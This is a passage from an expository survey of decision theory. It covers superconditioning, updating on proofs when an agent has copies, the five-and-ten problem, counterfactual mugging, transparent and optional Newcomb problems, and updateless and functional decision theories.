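We can often describe a change of mind as conditionalisation even if the agent couldn't state what it learned. Suppose your credence in a conjecture rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after an afternoon's thought. We can invent a proposition E that has probability 0.9 if the conjecture is true and 0.1 if it is false. Conditionalising on E would have had the same effect. This technique, called superconditioning, goes back to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, who proved in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, a suitable E exists unless the change gives positive credence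 to something that previously had credence 0. No suitable E exists for the traveller to Shangri-La, because he starts out certain that he didn't come by sea and ends up thinking it as likely as not.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends the result to all the credences that an agent might come to have. Let P be its present credences and P₁, P₂ and so on the possible later ones. One can represent all the changes together, as learning which member of a partition is true, if and only if there are weights Bᵢ, none negative and summing to 1, such that

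P(w) = Σ Bᵢ × Pᵢ(w) for every possibility w.

This is a general form of reflection. A credence of 0.5 satisfies it if the credence might move to 0.9 or 0.2, because 0.5 is the average of those values with weights of 3/7 and 4/7, but not if it might move only to 0.6 or 0.9, which are both higher. A thirder's credence in heads also violates it, because it is sure to fall from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although superconditioning can represent that change considered on its own.

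Huttegger argues that a change must meet this condition to count as rational learning, but that meeting it isn't enough. The larger space is a mathematical construction, and E may not correspond to anything the agent found out. For example, the magician in Maher's case will make you certain of heads or certain of tails. Your present credence of 0.5 is an average of 1 and 0, so the change meets the condition, even though he is sometimes only guessing. Huttegger also describes an agent that will adopt one of two sets of credences, each of which gives a probability of 0.9 to its having adopted the other. Many priors are averages of the two sets, so the change can meet the condition, but the agent will be badly wrong about which set it has adopted.

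Superconditioning also has no bearing on whether an agent should rank its options by its new credences. No reason for changing a credence is better than a proof, but an EDT agent that ranks its options by the new credence can still count the proof twice.

### Counting a proof twice

In an example from Finnveden, an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, and considers them independent. Its credence in X, the claim that both are true, is therefore 0.25. There are N copies of the agent. Half try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Each copy succeeds if its statement is true, and none has time to try both.

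An agent that has proved Y1 conditionalises, which raises its credence in X to 0.5. Betting alone, it would accept even odds. Suppose, though, that it follows EDT, cares about the total winnings of all the copies, and believes that those who proved Y2 will choose as it does. If X is true, all N copies have a proof and will bet. If X is false, Y2 must be false, and only the N/2 copies who worked on Y1 will bet. A bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $L if it is false is therefore worth

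0.5 × N × $1 − 0.5 × (N/2) × $L,

which is positive whenever L is below 2. The agent is willing to bet at 2 to 1. Judged from the prior, this policy loses money:

| | Prior credence | Copies who bet | Combined result at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements true | 1/4 | N | +$N |
| Exactly one true | 1/2 | N/2 | −$N |
| Neither true | 1/4 | 0 | $0 |

The expected result is a loss of $0.25N, and the policy breaks even at odds of 1 to 1. Proofs are more common if X is true, and the agent allows for this twice, once when it raises its credence in X and again when it counts how many copies are betting.

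In 2026 Finnveden added a pair of bets that exploits the mistake. The bookmaker offers one before the agent attempts its proof and the other only if it succeeds:

| | Bet before the attempt | Bet after a proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement is false | $0 | none | $0 |
| Both statements are true | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Only the agent's own statement is true | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |

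Before seeing a proof, the agent considers the two cases in which money changes hands equally likely, so it accepts the first bet. After seeing a proof, a lone bettor would value the second bet at −$0.25 and refuse it, but the EDT agent values it at 0.5 × $0.70N − 0.5 × $1.20 × N/2 = $0.05N and accepts.

This is only a weak Dutch book, because the agent neither gains nor loses money if its own statement is false. A bookmaker could make the loss certain by offering one more bet at the start, in which the agent wins $0.21 if both statements are true, loses $0.04 if exactly one is, and loses $0.09 if neither is. The agent values this bet at $0.01, so it accepts, and then loses at least $0.04 in every case it considers possible.

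Finnveden nevertheless considers the argument against updating on proofs somewhat weaker than the argument against updating on observations. As far as he can tell, his lottery case, in which an agent makes a thousand copies of itself if it wins, has no counterpart for logical learning. Situations like the one with Y1 and Y2 are also rarer than situations in which copies receive unreliable evidence about a fact they all share. The argument against updating on proofs also requires the agent to regard its choice as linked to the choices of copies that proved something else.

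A participant in the same discussion replies that only this last difference matters, and that it has nothing to do with logic. The calculations would be the same if Y1 and Y2 were claims about two constants of physics and the proofs were decisive experiments. The example also has nearly the same structure as Conitzer's case of White and Black, who share a bank account; proving Y1 corresponds to waking in the white room.

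The reply seems right about the structure, since in both the calculator bet and the case of the two proofs, the error depends on which choices the agent considers linked to its own. In the calculator bet, the agent gets the right odds if it also counts the copies with the opposite reading, provided that they face a corresponding bet. With the two proofs, the agent bets correctly at 1 to 1 if it counts only copies who proved the same statement, and incorrectly if it also counts the others. But this doesn't answer Finnveden's point about frequency, since noisy evidence about shared facts is much more common than pairs of proofs like these.

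An agent that kept its credence in X at 0.25 and counted every copy with a proof would bet at the right odds. But it would still have to do some logical learning, because working out which policy is best is itself a calculation. Anyone who wants to choose a policy from the prior therefore has to decide how much mathematics that prior should contain.

### Beliefs about one's own act

If an agent is a deterministic computer program, what it will do in a given situation is also a logical fact. A logically omniscient agent of this kind has credence 1 in one of its acts and credence 0 in all the others. EDT then can't compare the acts, since the ratio formula doesn't define credences conditional on acts with credence 0.

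The five-and-ten problem is the standard illustration. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the axioms allow it to expect any payoff from taking the $10. If it happens to expect $0, it takes the $5. It was right about what it would do, so nothing it sees afterwards will correct the mistake.

Reasoning by proof runs into the same trouble. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true. Conditional credence for logical inductors has a similar problem, because its definition assigns a value of 1 to every sentence when the condition has price zero. People can reason sensibly from some impossible premises. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who says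 that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. They think it unclear how well logical inductors can do the same.

However, the agent's false belief depends on its having zero credence that it will take the $10. If that credence is instead some ε above zero, its credence that it will take the $10 and receive $10 is also ε, and the ratio of the two is exactly 1. The agent then expects $10 from taking the $10, and takes it. The proposed repairs all rely on this.

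One option is for the agent to perform any act it is certain it won't perform, so that no such certainty could be correct. But then anyone who could influence its beliefs could make it do anything by convincing it that it wouldn't.

Another approach is to add small random trembles, so that the agent has at least a tiny probability of performing every act, and to see what it does as that probability approaches zero. Every conditional credence is then well defined. This works in the five-and-ten problem, but an act that happens only by accident may be poor evidence about what would follow if the agent chose it deliberately. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the agent's intentions but not its trembles. If the agent is sure that it intends to two-box, it will one-box only by accident, and the opaque box will still be empty. One-boxing then looks worthless, so the agent goes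 on intending to two-box. Agents that learn from experience have a related problem, because they gather little evidence about acts they seldom perform. An agent that starts out wrongly believing that an act would be disastrous may avoid it for a very long time.

A more elaborate repair gives the agent a conditional oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probability of one program's output given another's, including programs that consult the device themselves. The agent asks which bill would give it the better chance of winning, and takes that one. Any answer about an act of probability zero would count as correct, so the proposal also requires the oracle to be a limit of slightly inaccurate oracles, under each of which every possible set of answers has positive probability. Both acts then have positive probability under every oracle in the sequence, so the comparison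 always favours the $10, and in the limit the agent takes it with probability 1. Suitable oracles provably exist. Game theorists use a similar test, called trembling-hand perfection, to rule out unreasonable equilibria.

The construction handles choices between two acts, and can fail when a choice among three is built from two such choices. Suppose one program chooses between a payoff of 0 and handing control to a second program, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. They should reach 1, but in one stable outcome the first program always hands over control and the second always chooses 1/2. Along the sequence of inaccurate oracles, the first program may be more likely to choose 0 in the rare cases where the second chooses 1. This correlation leads the second program to avoid 1, even though neither act occurs in the limit.

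## When learning costs the agent money

Updating can cost an agent money even if the agent forgets nothing, has no copies and learns one plain fact. This can happen when a predictor responds to what the agent would do. After learning the fact, the agent then prefers an act that its earlier self would have wanted it to avoid.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and perfectly reliable predictor tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of the game before the toss, and you will never meet the predictor again.

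EDT and CDT both tell you to refuse. You are certain that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost you $100 and bring you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Paying is the better policy if its predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

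The planning argument for conditionalisation assumes that an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what its policy prescribes for evidence it doesn't receive. That assumption fails here, because the payoff after heads depends entirely on what the agent would do after tails. Once the agent sees tails and conditionalises, it leaves the heads payoff out of its calculation.

Nesov rules out more ordinary reasons to pay. If the game were repeated, paying could improve your chance of receiving $10,000 in the next round. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, this is why Yudkowsky would pay in a repeated game. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so you can't be paying to benefit other versions of yourself.

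One reader of the post compares the predictor to a neighbour who spent $100 on a lottery ticket for you while you were out. It was one of the last two tickets, and the prize was $10,000. The ticket lost, and the neighbour would like his money back. Several readers would repay him. Others replied that you have a friendship with him to maintain, and that he might have given you the prize even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket.

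A game that Weatherson describes has a similar structure, although nobody in it asks for money. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". An opponent who has accurately predicted her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses the result. If her announcement gives him no information, or surprises him, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

| | Up, he guesses heads | Up, he guesses tails | Down, he guesses heads | Down, he guesses tails |
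|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 40 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin landed tails | 40 | 28 | 0 | 44 |

After heads, the player should clearly say "up". After tails, EDT tells her to say "down". The opponent will almost certainly have predicted this and will guess tails, which gives her 44 points, whereas "up" would give her an average of 34. But if she says "down" after tails, saying "up" after heads reveals that the coin landed heads, and she gets only 40 points. Her strategy averages 42 points, while always saying "up" averages 127. By giving up 10 points after tails, she could have gained 180 after heads. Poker players bluff with weak hands for a similar reason, since opponents are then more likely to call the players' strong hands.

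Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" after tails, but not because of what happens after heads. Weatherson points out that replacing the 400 with any other positive number would not change either theory's advice after tails. But always saying "up" is the better strategy only if that number is above 60.

In a symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse gain nothing. CDT still recommends refusing. EDT recommends paying if you regard your choice after tails as good evidence of what you would have done after heads. This reasoning doesn't support paying in Nesov's original case, where you already know that you won't receive the $10,000.

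### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT both take the $1,000 when they see that the large box is full. The payoff depends only on what the agent sees and does, but the planning argument fails because the agent's policy affects its chance of receiving each piece of evidence. A policy of taking the $1,000 adds $1,000 to the payoff when the large box is full, but reduces the chance of a full box from 99% to 1%. An agent that already sees the full box has no reason to consider that chance.

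Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls people who would leave the money behind "insane". They predictably end up richer than followers of EDT or CDT, but he denies that this makes them more rational. Schwarz argues that differences in wealth matter only if the agents face the same choice. If a dinner host offers excellent food to people who have endorsed CDT, and rotten meat or stale bread to those who have endorsed EDT, the better meals are no evidence for CDT.

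The predictor fills the box according to what the agent would do on seeing it full, so the agent's way of choosing determines whether it is likely to face a full box or an empty one. The dinner guests, by contrast, get their menus because of opinions they have already expressed, whatever they would order. This difference weakens the comparison between an agent who sees a full box and a guest who has simply been offered a better choice.

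### Paying not to know

An agent that foresees this problem may try to avoid the information. In a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, the large box is opaque, but the experimenters will reveal its contents before the agent chooses unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the box if it expected the agent to end up taking only that box.

An EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes if it learns what the opaque box contains. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent expects to get $11,000 that way. If it doesn't find out, it will take only the opaque box and expects to get $990,000. So it pays the dollar to avoid finding out, and would pay up to $979,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way, so it won't pay anything.

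Good's theorem, that free information never has negative expected value, doesn't apply to this EDT agent, because its proof assumes that each possible finding is equally probable whether or not the agent looks. This agent considers the box 1% likely to be full if it looks and 99% likely if it doesn't. As with transparent boxes, the agent's policy is evidence about the box's contents.

The agent would end up a dollar richer if it kept its money and took only the opaque box whatever it saw, but it can't rely on itself to do that. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less damaging to EDT than their Torture case, where the dollar John pays doesn't protect any later choice.

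### Is refusing information irrational?

Arntzenius thinks that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. In his example, box A contains $10 or nothing, box B contains $1, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone carries out her instruction, she sees what is in the boxes, and by then she isn't quite sure what she typed. According to EDT, taking only A is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2 before she looks. Afterwards, taking both is worth $1 more than taking only A, whatever she saw, so she can predict that she will hope she typed "both".

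This violates Arntzenius's principle of Weak Desire Reflection, on which the value you give an act now should equal your expectation of the value you will give it later, if your future self will differ from you only in having conditionalised on more evidence. He supports the principle by imagining a friend who shares your initial credences and values but has seen more evidence. She can't tell you what she saw, but she can advise you. Surely you should take her advice, and your future self is like that friend.

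CDT satisfies the principle in Newcomb's problem, because it uses unconditional credences about the boxes, and the expected value of such a credence after learning equals its present value. EDT uses credences conditional on the act. If I ranges over what Mary might see, and V(A | I) is the value of act A given that she sees I, then:

expected later value of A = Σ P(I) × V(A | I)

present value of A under EDT = Σ P(I | A) × V(A | I)

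The two differ when the act is evidence about what she will see. If she types "only A", she is 90% likely to see $10, so EDT now values typing it at $9.

In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz proves that a conditional version of the principle follows from reflection about beliefs. This version requires that, on the supposition that you will later value an act at x, you value it at x now. Mary satisfies it because she will value taking only A at $10 if she sees the $10, and on the supposition that she will see it, she already does. An evidential decision theorist can therefore reply that Arntzenius's expectation uses the wrong weights. The reply doesn't remove the intuition about the friend, who would recommend taking both boxes whatever she had seen. Schwarz notes in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* that this gives two-boxers an argument besides the guaranteed extra $1,000.

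Arntzenius also describes free information that makes a follower of EDT lose money repeatedly. Mary is betting on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Without further information, she would back the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents per game. But before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she will win more by backing the Red Sox, and if she is going to lose, she will lose less by backing them. EDT therefore tells her to back the Red Sox every time, and she loses an average of 70 cents per game. A causal decision theorist with no opinion about which bet he will place continues to back the Yankees. Here too, the chance of each announcement depends on the policy. The predictor announces a win before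 90% of the games if she always backs the Yankees, but before only 10% if she always backs the Red Sox.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, draw on Michael Dummett's work on whether belief in backward causation can be coherent, and object that the example is subtly incoherent. One difficulty arises if a bettor backs the Red Sox when she hears that she will win her bet and the Yankees when she hears that she will lose it. If the Yankees are going to win the game, neither announcement can be true.

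Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong acts. Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better. But as with the prisoners who had seen red lights, grouping people by their evidence makes it harder to object when two-boxers group them by box contents.

Weatherson summarises a two-stage problem by Ian Wells that has led to a similar dispute. An EDT agent pays at the first stage to restrict its options at the second, and ends up poorer than a CDT agent. Ahmed considers the comparison unfair because the two agents have different expectations about their later choices. A CDT agent that expected to convert to EDT before the second stage would also pay. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations about what is in the opaque box, so Ahmed's objection would also undermine the argument that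 one-boxers are richer.

Paying to avoid information can look wasteful, even if the information is harmful. Ahmed and Salow discuss this for people with Allais's preferences, who may pay $1 to choose a gamble without first learning something, although they could have learned it and then chosen the same gamble for free. One defence, which Ahmed and Salow mention without endorsing, is that the free gamble was never really available, because these people know they would have chosen differently after learning. The same could be said of the EDT agent in Optional Newcomb. To keep its dollar, look and then take one box, it would have to be willing to take one box after looking.

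Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with a weaker principle called Conditionality, under which an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. For instance, it might program a computer with an instruction for each possible answer. The agent can't expect to do worse this way than by choosing a single act, because it can give the same instruction for every answer. With such a computer, the EDT agent in Optional Newcomb would keep its dollar and program the computer to take only the opaque box, whatever was inside. Deriving Good's theorem from Conditionality requires the further assumption that an agent who learns the answer will do what it would have programmed the computer to do, which is false of this agent.

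### Binding oneself and acting as if bound

Someone who says that updating has led an agent astray could mean that the agent should have committed itself to a plan in advance, that it should act as if it had, or that its updated credences are wrong. These claims need separate arguments.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the ability to bind oneself. An agent with this ability might have extra options, each leading directly to the outcome of some plan, or it might have the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because such an agent can carry out a plan only if the theory recommends every step, and then it would have carried out the plan anyway.

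EDT and CDT both recommend binding yourself in advance if you have the option. If you had known about Nesov's game before the toss, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. Before the toss, CDT assigns the contract a value of $4,950, because signing it would affect the prediction. At that point it assigns the later act of paying a value of −$50, because paying comes too late to affect the prediction and has a 50% chance of costing you $100. A causal decision theorist can therefore satisfy Weak Desire Reflection and still want to be bound.

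Whether you should commit to paying depends on which predictors you expect to meet. A reader of Nesov's post imagines another predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay in the original game. If you are sure to meet one of the two, you should commit to paying only if the chance of meeting the second is below about 33%.

Whether you should pay if you never had a chance to commit is more controversial. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one reader argues that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked. But you can wish you had signed a contract to pay without acting as if you had signed one.

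A case by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne shows that such conflicts can arise even if the agent learns nothing unexpected. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half as big as the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, accepting one more makes her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with a utility of −9. If she could bind herself, she would accept only a finite number.

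Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this is no objection to decision theory. Meacham rejects the principle behind this defence. On that principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The same principle would excuse refusing to pay in Nesov's game. Even if that excuse fails, one still needs an argument that the agent should pay. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, requires agents to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the start of their lives. Updateless theories also recommend paying.

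The agent's credences may still be correct. Suppose that after tails someone also offers her a $999 ticket that pays $1,000 if the coin landed tails. The best policy is to pay the predictor and buy the ticket. No single credence in heads would lead an EDT agent to do both, because she would pay the predictor only if her credence were above 1/101 and buy the ticket only if it were below 1/1,000. Someone who pays the predictor can therefore be certain that the coin landed tails. She should use that certainty when deciding whether to buy the ticket, even though she sets it aside when deciding whether to pay the predictor.

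## Choosing a policy from the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying the predictor in counterfactual mugging because it evaluates the agent's options from the prior. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai published the first version of the theory in August 2009, five months after Nesov published counterfactual mugging. The theory got its name later.

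### From the best act to the best policy

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks what an agent should output if it is a computer program with access to its own source code and to an input X containing everything it remembers and perceives. For each possible output Y, the agent considers what would follow if it returned Y on input X. Any other program that ran the same code, or different code with logically equivalent behaviour, on the same input would also return Y, as would happen with a predictor that simulates the agent. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program that may run the agent's code in several places.

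McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the proposal formally. Let H be a complete history of everything the agent cares about, U(H) its utility, and M(X, Y, H) the probability that H would occur if the agent returned Y on input X. The agent chooses the Y that maximises

Σ M(X, Y, H) × U(H).

The sum includes histories in which the agent never receives X. The agent doesn't set their probabilities to zero, although it can ignore any history that its output doesn't affect. In counterfactual mugging, the input is the news that the coin landed tails. The agent's response also affects the histories where it lands heads, because the predictor pays out in those histories only if the agent would pay after tails, so the agent pays. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it should work.

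In February 2010 Dai described a game that this version can fail. Two copies of an agent can't communicate. One sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2, and each must choose A or B. If their choices differ, each receives $10. Both copies want to maximise the total:

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

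The copy that sees 1 has no reason to prefer either letter, because it can't tell which one the other copy will choose. If both copies break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and win nothing. Dai had assumed that copies would coordinate by reasoning about the logical connections between their choices. In this game the copies have different inputs, and neither can work out what to do from those connections.

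Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a policy f before taking the input into account. It maximises

Σ M(f, H) × U(H)

and then returns f(X). The two policies worth $20 are still tied, but both copies now perform the same calculation and settle the tie in the same way. They select the same policy, each carries out its own part, and they win.

The earlier version would also win if the copy that saw 1 were certain that the other would choose B, and the copy that saw 2 were certain that the other would choose A. Nesov objected that whoever gave the copies these beliefs would have solved the game for them. A general method for forming beliefs would not justify either copy's certainty.

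*UDT1.01* compares Dai's first version to a team whose members each choose a move without coordinating with the others. They may settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them, as in the examples of imperfect recall. Choosing a policy avoids this, but the number of policies grows extremely fast. If an agent chooses between two acts ten times, and makes one of two possible observations between each choice and the next, it has to plan for 1,023 situations and choose among 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy one can imagine a predictor who rewards only that one.

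### When updating makes no difference

Updateless EDT treats having a policy π as evidence about the world. Let w be a world described in full, including the agent's acts, and let u(w) be its utility. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

V(π) = Σ P(w | π) × u(w).

If the agent receives exactly one piece of evidence in each world, we can group the worlds by that evidence:

V(π) = Σ P(E | π) × [ Σ P(w | E, π) × u(w) ].

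Under the other assumptions of the planning argument, P(E | π) = P(E), and the only part of the policy that matters after E is the act π(E). The expression in brackets is then the expected utility conditional on E and on performing π(E), which is what an updateful EDT agent maximises. The best policy therefore prescribes the act this agent would choose, for every E with positive probability. This result also covers the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which updateful and updateless EDT agents both take one box.

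Dai illustrates the agreement with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. A program predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. Suppose its policy is to give red a probability of q after seeing one red ball. This part of the policy matters only if the first ball is red, which has probability 1/2. Four of the remaining nine balls are then red, so this prediction contributes

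1/2 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the expected score. The best value of q is 4/9, which is also the credence that an agent would reach by conditionalising. The factor of 1/2 makes no difference to the answer.

Conditionalising and updateless agents both lack guidance on how to respond to evidence with a prior probability of zero. A conditionalising agent's credences given that evidence are undefined, and an updateless agent values all responses to it equally.

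### Three related theories

Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act at the start of its life. The theory uses ordinary credences and doesn't refer to source code or logical equivalence, so it is closer to an updateless version of EDT or CDT than to Dai's original proposal. Its evidential and causal forms can differ when a prediction was made before the agent existed. In that case, as with the predictor who works from DNA, only the evidential form recommends one-boxing.

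*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) extends the updateless approach to agents with copies, without giving them self-locating credences. At each awakening, Beauty may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about total winnings, buying at £x is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she will pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average across awakenings, buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she will pay only up to 50p. These limits look like those of a thirder and a halver, but the difference comes entirely from what she values. For agents who aren't exact copies, Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings", which are constraints on their joint choices that hold if both agents believe them. Two such agents in a prisoner's dilemma will both cooperate if they believe they will choose alike, which makes the belief true, whereas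 believing they will choose differently leads both to defect, which makes it false.

Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, recommends whichever output of the agent's decision procedure would have the best results. They don't condition on the agent's observation when evaluating an output, and they prefer a version that selects whole policies. Its recommendations can differ from those of updateless EDT when a policy is evidence of something that the decision procedure doesn't influence. Suppose a gene causes an illness and also inclines people towards a harmless policy. Updateless EDT counts this correlation against the policy, whereas functional decision theory leaves it out. Leaving it out requires determining what would be true if a mathematical function returned a value that it doesn't return, and there is no agreed account of how to do that.

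### Paying for a world that isn't actual

A natural objection is that someone who knows the coin landed tails has no reason to care about what would have happened after heads. Will MacAskill illustrates this with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you if you take that box, and the right one costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and would have left it out if she had expected you to take the left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. A policy of taking the left box even when you see the bomb almost certainly saves you $100, at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. Unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars, this policy is better under the prior, so an updateless agent will take the box with the bomb.

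Defenders of the policy can correctly reply that people who have it almost never see a bomb, but this gives little reassurance to someone who does see one.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) considers a predictor who repeats counterfactual mugging using the same coin toss. If each request is for $100 and carries a separate $10,000 prize, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 under the prior for each request. An updateless agent that has seen tails will therefore pay every time. After a hundred requests it has lost $10,000 on a toss whose result it knew from the beginning. Unlike in an ordinary repeated game, the coin is not tossed again, so the agent gets no new chance to win.

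One response is that the heads world may exist after all. *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that a general decision theory should by default allow that every mathematical structure may exist physically, and adds that an agent might care about other structures even if they don't exist. *Another attempt to explain UDT* makes the related suggestion that you can think of yourself as all your copies at once until you learn which one you are. This is a natural way for Beauty to think when she wakes, since she doesn't know which day it is, but it is less natural after the coin toss, when you already know which world you are in.

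Another response appeals to what the agent values. If it wants to maximise the money for some cause, averaged across worlds by their prior probabilities, paying achieves that. But people also seem to have indexical values, preferences that refer to themselves and their own situation, such as wanting to be safe in the world they actually live in. Dai raises this difficulty in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. UDT's utility function is defined over complete histories and can't express such values, so using UDT means assuming that agents don't have them.

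Dai also notes that indexical values aren't stable under reflection. Before the toss, you want to do well however the coin lands, but after tails you care only about how you do in that case. If you could foresee the change, you would want to prevent it, for the same reason you would want to bind yourself to pay. This explains why you might give up your indexical values beforehand, but not why you should act against them if you still have them.

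### Two questions, or one?

MacAskill argues that the right act can differ from what the right sort of person would do. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Similarly, one could say CDT or EDT determines the right act after tails, while an updateless theory determines the best policy to have. According to the researcher Abram Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also separates the two questions. It accepts the updateless recommendations, but explains them as a way of cooperating with one's past self rather than as part of decision theory.

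Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces the opposing view to Yudkowsky and Soares's intuition that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. On this view, if people who leave the $1,000 in the transparent box do better, leaving it is rational.

In 2026 Demski argued that the questions about acts and policies aren't independent. An adviser can take an agent's credences and options as given and recommend an act, but a designer has to ask how an agent that follows a certain decision procedure could come to face the problem. Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a rule that takes a decision procedure and produces a world, perhaps at random. The rule may use the procedure's outputs in several situations, including hypothetical ones.

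Some familiar problems can't be set up consistently for agents who follow certain procedures. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. If everyone enjoyed it and followed CDT, they would all smoke with or without the lesion, so smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion. If only one person followed CDT and knew it, the statistics about other people wouldn't apply to her. Either way, a follower of CDT who understands herself can't have the credences the problem describes. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticise a theory for its advice to an agent misinformed about its own situation.

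He proposes two ways to exclude such cases. One, observation calibration, requires an agent's credences after an observation to match the actual probabilities given that observation, when the agent's own procedure is in use. Transparent Newcomb passes this test. An agent that would take the $1,000 rarely sees a full box, but when it does, it is right to be certain that the million is there. The predictor can also consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box without ever filling the box.

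Subjective-state calibration requires credences to be accurate across all the occasions on which the procedure is consulted, including those that the predictor only imagines. Transparent Newcomb, as usually described, fails this requirement because the imagined agent is certain that a box is full when there may be no money in it. The problem meets the requirement only if the predictor imagines an agent that knows it might be imaginary. But such an agent has a reason to leave the $1,000 even if it conditionalises, because its choice may determine whether the predictor fills the real box.

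Demski favours observation calibration because it seems more general. Superconditioning can turn almost any problem that meets the other standard into one that meets observation calibration, whereas the reverse conversion seems to require limits on what predictors can do. He admits that the two might be equally general. If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, leaving the $1,000 and paying in counterfactual mugging are both correct, and there is no separate question about acts on which CDT or EDT could be right.

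The argument depends heavily on judging procedures by their average results. Someone can accept Demski's definition of a decision problem and still care only about results given what she has seen. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects this ex ante standard for this kind of reason. Lewis argued in 1981 that decision theory should advise agents who are only partly rational, including those who don't know themselves well. Demski answers that nobody would deliberately design an agent with such flaws, and that an agent without introspection could still learn about itself from its behaviour. He accepts that real agents are often miscalibrated, and thinks a fuller theory would replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

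His other argument doesn't require averaging. We recognise something as a single agent partly because its parts and choices serve common purposes, so a good theory shouldn't make an agent's choices work against one another. One precise version of this requires that no other policy would be better from the point of view of every situation in which the agent chooses. Followers of CDT violate this requirement in symmetric counterfactual mugging. They refuse to pay after either result, but would have been better off in both cases if they had always paid.

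In Nesov's original version, paying is better if the coin lands heads and worse if it lands tails, so the requirement allows either policy. Demski suggests that the right answer may depend on the agent's uncertainty about its values. If the agent cares only about the actual world, and regards the result of the toss as partly determining its values, it may refuse. If it has a single fixed utility function for all worlds, it should pay. The proposal, which Demski describes as unfinished, as it stands supports a limited form of updatelessness that rules out choices that leave an agent worse off in every case but doesn't require sacrifices for the sake of other worlds.

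### Which prior?

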